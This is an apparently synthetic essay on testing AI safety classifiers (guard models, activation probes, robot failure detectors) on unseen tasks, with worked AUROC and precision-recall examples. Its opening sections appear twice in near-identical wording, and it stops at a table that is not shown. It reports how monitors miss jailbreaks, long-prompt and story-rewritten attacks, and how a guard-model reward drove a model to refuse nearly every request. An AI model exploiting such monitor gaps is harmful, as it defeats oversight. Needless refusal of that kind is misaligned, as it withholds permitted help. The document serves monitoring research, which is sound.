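# Testing whether a learned safety classifier separates safe from unsafe behaviour on unseen tasks

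## What is tested: classifiers, tasks and policies

A learned safety classifier is a model trained to give unsafe cases a higher numerical score than safe ones. AI companies run such classifiers on the requests that users send to chatbots, and roboticists use them to stop a robot whose movement is going wrong. Developers also use the scores in training to steer a model away from behaviour that the classifier rates as unsafe. Classifiers are eventually used on tasks that were absent from their training data, and good results on familiar tasks are weak evidence of how well they will work on new ones. Developers can test this by keeping some tasks out of training and checking whether unsafe cases from those tasks still score higher than safe ones.

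*SAFE* (2025) introduced a failure detector of the same name and tested it on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten robot-arm tasks, each with its own instruction, objects and layout. The researchers had a robot attempt each task 50 times and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. They chose three tasks at random and kept those 150 attempts for the final test. Of the 350 attempts at the other seven tasks, they used 210 to train the detector and 140 to choose its settings and measure its performance on familiar tasks. If the detector scores failed attempts at the three held-out tasks higher than successful ones, it has learned something about failure that carries over between tasks. If it doesn't, it may have learned only what failure looks like in the other seven.

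The classifier scores the behaviour of a model called the policy, which in this example is the robot controller. The controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A policy can also be a chatbot or a software agent. A task is a goal and its setting. An evaluator can draw many cases from one task, and in this example each case is one attempt. A task is unseen if none of its cases were used to train the classifier, tune it or set its threshold.

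### Four kinds of safety classifier

A guard model is a language model that screens the text going into or coming out of another model. *ProGuard* (2025) defines it as a model that takes a user's query, and optionally the answer, and labels each safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harm categories. Some guard models also accept images, such as Llama Guard 4, which *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) uses as a baseline. When the output is a word, the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score.

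Guard models are trained on labels from people and, to a large extent, from other models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on the label for each unlabelled sample. The votes matched a human-labelled validation set with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines the share of unsafe cases found with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and 1 is perfect). *GLiGuard* (2026) takes its safe and unsafe labels from human annotators, but GPT-4.1 supplied the finer labels for the category of harm and the type of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safety training).

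A probe is a small classifier that reads another model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a second language model would. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

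Failure detectors monitor a robot during an attempt and continually update a score. They may use camera images, planned movements or the policy's activations, so some, such as the *SAFE* detector, are also probes. *SAFE* needs only one training label per attempt, success or failure, and no record of when the failure occurred. *FailureSpot* (2026) adds labels for 15 per cent of individual moments and reports separate results for whole attempts and for moments. A detector can be good at recognising failed attempts but poor at locating the moment of failure, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was scored.

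A safety critic scores an action in a given state by what is likely to follow from it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one for simulated robots on a plain indicator of whether an incident, such as a fall, had happened. Their critic *Q* satisfies

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) · *γ* · E[*Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

where *I*(*s*) is 1 if state *s* is an incident and 0 otherwise, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, E is the average over what may come next, and *γ* is a discount that makes distant incidents count for less. Only the incidents need labels. Training passes the signal backwards through the equation, from a fall to the step before it and from there to earlier steps.

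Camera images come with no such indicator. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026, preprint) uses a vision-language model to rate each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. It passes a weighted sum of the ratings through a logistic regression fitted to one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The resulting critic estimates the worst safety margin still to come. It gives higher values to safer actions, the reverse of the other classifiers, so an evaluator has to flip the sign before comparing them.

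## What is tested: classifiers, tasks and policies

A learned safety classifier is a trained model that outputs a numerical score, which should be higher for unsafe cases than for safe ones. AI companies run these classifiers on users' requests to chatbots, and roboticists use them to stop robots whose movements are going wrong. Developers also use the scores in training to steer a model away from behaviour that the classifier rates as unsafe. A classifier will eventually be applied to tasks that were absent from its training data, and good results on familiar tasks are weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Testing this means keeping some tasks out of training and checking whether unsafe cases from those tasks still score higher than safe ones.

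LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, has ten tasks, each with its own instruction, objects and layout. For *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector of the same name, researchers had a robot attempt each task 50 times and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. They set aside three tasks at random. Of the 350 attempts at the other seven tasks, they used 210 to train the detector and 140 to choose its settings and measure its performance on familiar tasks. They used the 150 attempts at the three reserved tasks only for the final test. If failed attempts at those three tasks score higher than successful ones, the detector has learned something about failure that carries over between tasks. If they don't, it may have learned only what failure looks like in the seven tasks it was trained on.

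The policy is the model whose behaviour the classifier scores. In this example it is a robot controller, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A policy can also be a chatbot or a software agent. A task is a goal with its setting, from which an evaluator can draw many cases. In this example, a case is one attempt. A task is unseen if none of its cases were used to train the classifier, tune it or set its threshold.

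### Four kinds of safety classifier

A guard model is a language model that screens the text going into or coming out of another model. *ProGuard* (2025) defines it as a model that labels a user's query, and optionally the answer, as safe or unsafe under a predefined list of harm categories. Some guard models also accept images; *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes one, Llama Guard 4, among its baselines. When the output is a word, the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score.

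The labels used to train guard models come from people and, to a large extent, from other models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Several Qwen models voted on the label for each unlabelled sample. The votes matched a human-labelled validation set with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines the share of unsafe cases found with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and 1 is perfect). *GLiGuard* (2026) uses safe and unsafe labels from human annotators, but GPT-4.1 labelled the category of harm and the type of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safety training).

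A probe is a small classifier that reads another model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing an input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the model already computes the activations, a probe adds very little computation, less than a ten-thousandth of what they estimate a language model would need for the same job. Cybersecurity experts labelled both the short attack prompts and harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

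Failure detectors output a score that is updated throughout a robot's attempt at a task. Their inputs can include camera images, planned movements or the policy's activations. The *SAFE* detector uses activations, so it is also a probe. It is trained with one label per attempt, succeeded or failed, which does not record when the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) adds labels for individual moments, on an annotation budget of 15 per cent, and reports separate results for whole attempts and for moments. A detector can be good at recognising failed attempts but poor at locating when the failure began.

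A safety critic scores an action in a given state by what is likely to follow from it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one for simulated robots on a plain indicator of whether an incident, such as a fall, had happened. Their critic *Q* estimates the chance of a future incident through the equation

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *I*(*s*) + (1 − *I*(*s*)) · *γ* · E[*Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

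where *I*(*s*) is 1 if state *s* is an incident and 0 otherwise, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, E is the average over what may come next, and *γ* is a discount that makes distant incidents count for less. Nobody has to label the steps that lead up to a fall. Training passes the signal backwards through the equation, from the fall to the step before it and from there to earlier steps.

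A robot that works from camera images often has no such indicator. In the preprint *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) had a vision-language model rate each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. They combined the ratings in a sum with hand-set weights, then fitted a logistic regression from that sum to a single label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened. The critic trained on the resulting estimates predicts the worst safety margin still to come. It gives safer actions higher values, unlike the other classifiers, so an evaluator has to flip its sign before comparing them.

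### From a score to a flag

An operator acts on a score by picking a threshold and flagging every case above it. *VLA-Scope* (2026), a preprint on predicting robot failures, reports the outcome for 1,400 attempts after the robot had executed ten actions. Of these, 649 failed and 751 succeeded. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the preprint.

| | Attempt failed | Attempt succeeded |
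|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 389 | 271 |
| Not flagged | 260 | 480 |
| Total | 649 | 751 |

The true positive rate is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags, here 389 of 649, or 59.9 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 271 of 751, or 36.1 per cent. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. A threshold and its two rates are called an operating point. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, and it does not depend on a threshold. For these attempts it was 0.685, where 0.5 is chance.

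A detector scores a moving robot repeatedly during each attempt, so the score could cross the threshold at many points. *SAFE* counts a successful attempt as a false positive if its score exceeds the threshold at any moment. Two detectors with the same false positive rate per moment can therefore have very different rates per attempt.

### What can be new at test time

New cases of a known task are the mildest kind of novelty. The detector was not trained on the 140 attempts in the opening example, but its training data included the same instructions, objects and layouts. A new task changes all three together. Changes of condition, such as the shifted cameras, rearranged layouts and reworded instructions in *VLA-Scope*, fall between the two. They affect the policy as well as the classifier. The robot failed in 27.5 per cent of attempts under a changed layout and in 77.5 per cent under a changed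 camera.

For text classifiers, the larger shift is often to a new dataset, with different sources, formatting and labelling rules. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a single-author workshop paper, Fomin (2026) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones across 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets held out of training one at a time.

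Some of the drop in a classifier's score on a new dataset can come from the labels. The Qwen Team gave its guard model a third label, "controversial", which a user may count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On the Aegis dataset, the largest version reached an F1 of 91.4 per cent in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, the same model scored higher in loose mode (82.8) than in strict mode (68.9), because the two datasets' annotators drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

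A classifier can miss a harmful request it would otherwise catch if the request comes in a new kind of attack, and its result on one new kind is a poor guide to its result on another. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on jailbreaks and very long prompts that they had kept out of training. At a single threshold, their simplest probe, which averages over the whole prompt, caught 86 per cent of plain attacks, 30 per cent of such attacks altered by known jailbreak methods, and under 1 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts. The design they selected for further work caught more than 90 per cent of all three kinds, but only 58 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

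The policy can also be new, and different policies fail in different ways. On LIBERO-10, *SAFE* found that one VLA, OpenVLA, mostly froze or shook in the middle of a task, while another, π0-FAST, moved the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. There is no obvious reason to expect a detector trained to recognise the first kind of failure to recognise the second. Classifiers that read activations face a further obstacle because two policies may represent the same things differently, which is why the researchers trained separate detectors for two versions of a single VLA.

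### Unseen by whom

A task that is new to the classifier may already have been used to train the rest of the system. In the opening example, the robot policies had already been fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the three reserved tasks were new only to the classifier. The same researchers also tested a real robot on 13 tasks, again reserving three, and gathered no demonstrations to train the policy. This comes closer to testing both the classifier and the policy on new tasks, though the policy's earlier training on a large robot dataset may well have included similar ones.

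It matters whether a task is new only to the classifier or also to the policy, because in deployment it is often new to both. According to *SAFE*, VLAs succeed at 80 to 90 per cent of attempts on tasks they trained on and at 30 to 60 per cent on others. A policy may also fail on unfamiliar tasks in ways it never does on familiar ones, and a classifier tested only on failures from familiar tasks has not been tested on those.

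The third component is the larger pretrained model whose features the probe uses. That model may have been trained on the tasks or prompts in the test set, even if they were held out of the probe's own training. The separation that the probe finds may then depend on features that would be less informative for a task new to the larger model.

Outsiders often cannot establish what data a guard model was trained on. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of the common guard models, and describes it as in-house for both Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, with no number of samples for Llama Guard 4. That data may or may not include a given public benchmark. For such a model, "unseen" can only mean that nobody outside the developer knows of an overlap between the training data and the test. This is a much weaker claim than the one the robot researchers could make about their three tasks.

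### Two uses of a score

The first use is to flag cases at run time without changing the policy. A flag may stop the robot, hand control to a person, block a chatbot's answer or send a doubtful prompt to a slower but better classifier.

The second use is to tune the policy, with the score as a reward, a penalty or a filter on training data. A score used this way is a safety signal. The Qwen Team tried the simplest version on a small language model, giving a reward of 1 for each response that the guard model labelled safe and 0 for any other. With the model's reasoning mode off, the share of responses that a separate guard model rated safe rose from 64.7 to 100 per cent after tuning, but the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent. The guard model's labels may have been good enough for flagging, but using them as a reward trained the model to refuse almost every request.

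A classifier used for flagging must score the cases the current policy produces so that a single threshold separates safe from unsafe. A classifier used for tuning must correctly rank alternative outputs for the same prompt or state, and keep doing so as the policy shifts towards outputs the classifier rates as safer.

Some systems use a critic both to block actions and to train the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic on an easier task, such as a four-legged robot walking at 0.3 metres per second, and then used it on a harder one, such as walking at 0.4. On the harder task, the critic blocked actions whose estimated risk was too high and added a penalty to the policy's training. Tayal and Nambi use their critic only in training. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the policy learns from the task reward alone; elsewhere, the policy learns only to raise the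 critic's value. The finished robot runs without the critic, so any mistake the policy learned from it goes into use without a second check.

### Task failure and safety violation

The detectors in *SAFE*, *VLA-Scope* and *FailureSpot* learn from task failure, whereas the two safety critics learn from safety violations. A high AUROC for one label is not evidence of a high AUROC for the other, because a robot can fail safely or succeed unsafely. For example, a robot that leaves a cup where it was has failed at its task without harming anything, while one that delivers the cup but knocks a knife off the table has succeeded and done something unsafe.

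Studies that measure both safety and task performance can find that one improves while the other worsens. When Srinivasan and colleagues had a simulated hand turn a cube, the version with the critic dropped the cube least often, but a version without it turned the cube better. Tayal and Nambi report improvements in both over an earlier method, SafeVLA, with 57 per cent less accumulated safety cost and a success rate 0.13 higher.

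Labels for text also combine different criteria. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives the single label "unsafe" to everything that its source datasets mark as harmful, toxic, against policy or deserving of refusal. The label may also apply to either the prompt or the answer, so a dangerous request that meets a polite refusal is unsafe if the prompt is labelled and safe if the answer is. The following sections therefore report each result with the label that the study used.

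## Computing AUROC and knowing what it leaves out

### Drawing the curve and counting the pairs

An evaluator draws a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve. If every unsafe case scores above every safe one, the curve runs straight up the left side and along the top, and the area is 1. Random scores produce a curve near the diagonal and an area of about 0.5.

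Suppose that three unsafe cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four safe cases score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Flag scores of at least | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and a height of 1 over the rest. The area under it is 1/12 + 9/12, or about 0.83.

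Counting pairs gives the same number without a drawing. With *m* unsafe cases scoring *u*₁ to *u*ₘ and *n* safe cases scoring *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

AUROC = (1 / *mn*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(*u*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ) + ½ · 1(*u*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The unsafe case at 0.9 outscores all four safe cases, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each. That makes 10 of 12 pairs, again 0.83. Statisticians know the count of correctly ordered pairs as the Mann–Whitney statistic. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives a further reading of AUROC, as the average true positive rate when every false positive rate counts equally.

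When a guard model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", many examples have tied scores, and its AUROC reduces to (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2. At the operating point in the VLA-Scope table above, this gives 0.62, while the underlying scores give 0.685. Evaluators who have access to the scores should therefore compute AUROC from them.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that safe cases tend to score higher than unsafe ones. Hand points out that reversing the predictions then raises the AUROC above 0.5. But knowing whether to reverse them requires labels from that task, which an operator facing a new task doesn't have. On unseen LIBERO tasks with the OpenVLA policy, one of the baseline detectors in *SAFE* had an AUROC of 0.47, close enough to 0.5 that the difference may be noise. With an AUROC of 0.2 on an unseen task, the operator would do worse than chance and stop the wrong attempts.

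### Why AUROC suits comparisons between tasks

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of cases that are unsafe. If each of the four safe cases above appeared ten times, 100 of 120 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would still be 0.83. The AUROC stays the same only if the added safe cases score like the existing ones. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks would lower it because those prompts are harder to classify.

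Base rates differ widely between tasks. In one simulator used for *SAFE*, the robot failed in 12 per cent of attempts to put an eggplant in a basket and in 57 per cent of attempts to stack a cube. A detector that scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on both tasks, so an evaluator can compare the two results against the same baseline.

AUROC does not depend on the units of the score. Squaring positive scores, taking their logarithm or applying any other transformation that preserves their order leaves AUROC unchanged. It can therefore compare two versions of the *SAFE* detector, one that outputs a number between 0 and 1 and another that outputs a running total that can reach the number of steps in the attempt. However, the transformation has to be the same for all cases. Raising the scores on only one task can change the pooled AUROC even though the AUROC within each task stays the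 same.

AUROC needs no threshold, so it measures how reliably unsafe cases score higher than safe ones on an unseen task without testing whether a threshold set on familiar tasks still works there.

### What a high AUROC can hide

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss most unsafe cases at the false positive rates that are practical for a busy monitor. Suppose that safe and unsafe scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their means are *d* standard deviations apart. Then AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to *d* = 2.33. A threshold that only 1 per cent of safe cases exceed is also 2.33 standard deviations above the safe mean. This puts it at the mean of the unsafe scores, so the classifier misses half of the unsafe cases.

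The table extends this calculation to other values and adds the share of flags that are correct if one case in 1,000 is unsafe.

| AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 1% false positives | Correct flags | Unsafe cases caught at 0.1% false positives | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 8% | 58% | 37% |

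Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cases are unsafe. If scores for safe and unsafe cases are normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would catch 50 of the unsafe cases. It would also flag 999 safe cases, so about one flag in 21 would be right. Real scores rarely fit this assumption, so the true figures could be better or worse.

Two classifiers with the same AUROC can catch different shares of unsafe cases at the same false positive rate. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.8. In the first, the positive cases (here, the unsafe ones) were spread evenly over the range of scores and the negative cases were concentrated at the bottom. In the second, the positives were concentrated at the top and the negatives were spread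 evenly. These distributions imply that, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the first classifier catches 32 per cent of positives and the second catches 4 per cent. The order reverses at high false positive rates. At 50 per cent, the first catches 84 per cent and the second 94 per cent.

Curves often cross in this way. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, and on only one dataset was any classifier best along the entire curve. He expects crossings especially between similar classifiers, such as successive versions of a model that a developer improves in small steps. A new version may therefore have a slightly higher AUROC but perform worse in the part of the curve that the operator will use.

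### Measures to report beside it

The most direct addition to AUROC is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. It suits an operator who knows how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. It also needs many safe cases, since even with 1,000 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent means a single false alarm. Robot studies are usually much smaller. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7 per cent of its LIBERO-10 attempts, so the 150 attempts at the three reserved tasks in *SAFE* would include about 80 successes. One false alarm among 80 is a rate of 1.25 per cent, so the test could not measure performance at 1 per cent. AUROC uses all of the roughly 5,600 pairs of one success and one failure, which makes it steadier, although pairs that share an attempt are far from independent.

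Partial AUROC is the area under the curve over a limited range of false positive rates, such as 0 to 1 per cent. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate within it. For the two simulated classifiers with an AUROC of 0.8, this average is 0.25 for the one that does well at low false positive rates and 0.02 for the other. Partial AUROC is preferable when the operator can name a range of acceptable false positive rates but not a single value. The evaluator has to fix the range before seeing the results, because a different range could favour a different classifier.

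A precision–recall curve shows the quality of the flags themselves. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. If *π* is the base rate, then

precision = *π* · TPR / (*π* · TPR + (1 − *π*) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. To estimate the area under the curve, an evaluator can take the precision at the score of each unsafe case and average the results. In the seven-case example, the precisions at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the area is 0.81. With every safe case repeated ten times, they fall to 1, 1/6 and 3/13, and the area falls to 0.47, while AUROC doesn't move.

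This sensitivity to the base rate is useful when the test contains the same proportion of unsafe cases as deployment will. Otherwise, precision in the test poorly predicts precision in deployment, and the evaluator would do better to put the expected base rate into the formula. The sensitivity also makes areas under the precision-recall curve hard to compare between tasks. As Saito and Rehmsmeier explain, a random classifier's area equals the base rate, which would be 0.12 for the eggplant task and 0.57 for the cube task.

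*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on detecting robot failures, uses the area under the precision–recall curve in its main results. On any one task with a given policy, all the detectors judge the same attempts, so comparing their areas is sound. The area also depends on how often the policy fails, which makes comparisons across tasks unsound. With the policy π0.5, the area for the combined detector is 0.63 on a task called Cups and 0.96 on one called Stack T, but a reader needs the failure rates to know how much of the gap is due to detection.

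None of these measures tests calibration. A score is calibrated if, among the cases that receive 0.8, about 80 per cent are unsafe, and likewise for other values. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a classifier can have a perfect AUROC and badly calibrated probabilities. Calibration matters when someone will treat the score as the probability that a case is unsafe and use it to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If missing an unsafe case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the best policy is to flag every case with a probability above 0.1.

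A classifier can also easily lose its calibration on new tasks, because calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.9 is the correct probability that a case is unsafe when half of all cases are unsafe. If only one case in 1,000 is unsafe, and the scores within each class are distributed as before, the same score corresponds to a risk of about 0.9 per cent. The AUROC is unchanged because the classifier still ranks cases equally well, but an operator who reads the score as a probability would overstate the risk about a hundredfold.

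### Hand's objection and the reply

The weaknesses described so far were familiar before 2009. Hand raised a deeper one, which is that AUROC judges different classifiers by different standards. His argument starts from the cost of errors. Let *c* be the weight on a missed unsafe case and 1 − *c* the weight on a false alarm. The expected cost at a threshold *t* is

*L*(*t*) = *c* · *π* · (1 − TPR(*t*)) + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *π*) · FPR(*t*)

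For each value of *c*, some threshold minimises this cost. An evaluator who doesn't know *c* can average the minimum cost over a range of plausible values, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand showed that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. It gives more weight to thresholds near which many cases score, and the value of *c* for which such a threshold is best varies between classifiers. One classifier may therefore be judged mainly on situations where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and another mainly on situations where the two are equally bad. But how bad a miss is depends on the application, not on the classifier. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

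Hand proposed an alternative to AUROC, the H measure, which applies one fixed set of weights to every classifier. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) gives these weights as a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest where a miss and a false alarm are equally serious. That default is awkward for safety classifiers, since few operators would regard a missed attack and a needless flag as equally serious. Hand recommends that researchers with a view on how serious each error is use their own weights and report the standard H measure alongside.

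Flach and colleagues do not dispute the derivation, but they reply that it concerns AUROC as a summary of classification loss. They argue that AUROC has the same meaning for every classifier when it is used to measure ranking.

They also reply that it is too optimistic to assume the operator always finds the best threshold, partly because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. They instead set the threshold to the score of a randomly drawn case, independently of the costs. If every balance of costs and base rates counts equally, the expected loss is then (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4 for every classifier.

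The criticism of optimal thresholds is stronger for unseen tasks, because an operator sets the threshold on familiar tasks and can't check it on the new one. The proposed replacement, picking a threshold by drawing a case at random, is less persuasive as a description of practice. Nobody running a monitor does this, and even a perfect classifier would then have an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.275 for one with an AUROC of 0.95. The ranking interpretation is a more useful defence of AUROC here, because the aim is to find out whether unsafe cases still score higher than safe ones on an unseen task. Hand's objection doesn't affect that use, but it does count against choosing between two classifiers for deployment by AUROC alone.

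### Precision–recall curves when unsafe cases are rare

A second dispute is whether ROC plots mislead readers when negatives far outnumber positives, as Saito and Rehmsmeier argue. They take a point on one simulated classifier's ROC curve where it catches 500 of 1,000 positives. With 1,000 negatives, it also flags 160 negatives, and about three-quarters of its flags are correct. With 10,000 negatives, it flags 1,600, and about a quarter of its flags are correct. The point is in the same place on the ROC plot in both cases, but the precision–recall plot shows the drop.

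They also retested programs that search for microRNA genes, on a dataset of 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. One program, MiRFinder, had an AUROC of 0.772 and a precision–recall area of 0.106. Another, RNAmicro, had a higher AUROC, 0.886, but a lower precision–recall area, 0.054.

Many researchers have concluded that precision–recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers making that claim, 167 of them without a citation, and argue that it is wrong. In their proof, they express both areas using the false positive rate at each positive case's score. AUROC is 1 minus the plain average of those rates. In the seven-case example, the rates are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, so the average is 1/6 and the AUROC is 5/6. Precision–recall area first divides each rate by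 the share of all cases scoring above that point. Few cases score above a high threshold, so this division gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

Four cases ranked from highest score to lowest as safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe have an AUROC of 0.25 and a precision–recall area of 0.50. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises the AUROC to 0.50, but the precision–recall area rises to 0.75 after the top swap and only 0.58 after the bottom one. The better measure therefore depends on where in the ranking errors matter most, and McDermott and colleagues conclude that the rarity of positives doesn't determine the choice.

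They recommend AUROC for comparing models when no particular use is in mind. They also recommend it when missed positives are very harmful, because the operator will then set a low threshold and errors among the highest-scoring examples won't matter. The area under the precision–recall curve suits cases where false positives are the main concern, such as choosing candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

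Safety monitoring fits neither description well. Missing an unsafe case may be very harmful, which argues for a low threshold. But when only one case in 1,000 is unsafe, a low threshold would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle, so the operator ends up with a high one. The true positive rate at a false positive rate that reviewers can handle measures performance in that situation more directly than either area.

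McDermott and colleagues also argue that if positives are much more common in one group than in another, improving the ranking within the high-prevalence group tends to raise precision–recall area the most. This matters for tests with several tasks. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5 and 1 per cent and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Picking by precision–recall area lowered AUROC in the group with fewer positives, while picking by AUROC raised it in both groups. On four real datasets, the effect grew with the difference in positive rates between groups, and results were mixed where the rates were similar. The formal proof also assumes perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group.

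If the groups are tasks, the same reasoning suggests that a developer who selects a detector by its precision–recall area pooled across all tasks may favour the tasks on which the robot fails most often. A task with rare failures would have little effect on the choice, even if those failures were the dangerous ones.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly discuss what people can learn from a plot about a finished classifier at a realistic base rate. McDermott and colleagues object to choosing between models by the area under the precision–recall curve, but they accept that the curves can inform people deploying a model. Without contradicting either paper, an evaluator can use AUROC to test separability on an unseen task and a precision–recall curve to show how reliable the classifier's flags would be.

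### Turning a trajectory into one score

AUROC needs one score per case, so an evaluator has to combine the step-by-step scores of a robot or agent monitor. The choice of method can reverse the result. In the example below, a safe attempt scores 0.2 at each of its ten steps. An unsafe attempt lasts five steps and scores 0.9 at the third step and 0.1 at the rest.

| Attempt | Last step | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
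|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.26 |

Using only the last step's score misses a danger that has already passed, unless the classifier carries earlier evidence forward. Averaging the scores dilutes a short unsafe episode in a long record, which may partly explain why the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested caught so few attacks inside very long prompts.

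The maximum score suits a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a constant threshold. *SAFE* computes AUROC from the maximum score over the whole attempt, but its proposed alarm uses a threshold that varies over time. Its AUROC therefore describes a slightly different alarm from the one it proposes.

A single noisy step can determine the maximum, and this is more likely in longer attempts. If a safe attempt has a 1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold at each step, independently of the others, it has a 63 per cent chance of a false alarm over 100 steps and 95 per cent over 300. Smoothing reduces the noise. Seligmann and colleagues smooth one of their two signals, which measures how far the robot's successive plans disagree, by updating the score to 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the new reading. After a run of zeros, one reading of 1 raises the score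 to only 0.1, and it takes seven in a row to raise the score above 0.5, so smoothing also delays the alarm.

A running sum depends most heavily on the length of the attempt. One version of the *SAFE* detector adds up a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so its total can only grow, and a long uneventful attempt can score higher than a short disastrous one. In LIBERO, this would have made the detector look better than it was. The simulator ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run to a maximum length. Failed attempts are therefore always the longest, and a detector that only counted steps would identify them perfectly.

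The researchers dealt with this by computing the AUROC only from scores up to the step at which the shortest attempt at each task ended. In their other simulator and on the real robot, all attempts at a task already ran for the same time, whether they succeeded or failed. Equal lengths within a task prevent a step counter from separating that task's failures from its successes, but the counter can still have an advantage in the pooled AUROC if longer tasks fail more often. An evaluator can check for this by using each case's number of steps as its score and reporting the resulting AUROC next to the classifier's.

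Reducing a trajectory to one score also discards the time of the alarm. A detector that reacts in the last second can have the same AUROC as one that reacts early enough to prevent damage. Seligmann and colleagues measure the delay as the fraction of the attempt that passes before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 1. They average this over the failed attempts, plot it against precision at different thresholds and take the area under the curve. Lower values are better. STAC, a method that compares many sampled plans from one moment to the next, had a precision–recall area of 1.00 and a delay area of 0.30 on ten long simulated tasks with the policy X-VLA. The detector built by Seligmann and colleagues had a lower precision–recall area, 0.94, but a better delay area, 0.19.

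## Choosing what to hold out

A test result supports claims only about new cases that differ from the training data in the same ways the test cases did. So before splitting the data, an evaluator has to decide how the cases in real use will differ from the training data. The table lists the usual choices of what to hold out, roughly in order from the weakest claim they support to the strongest.

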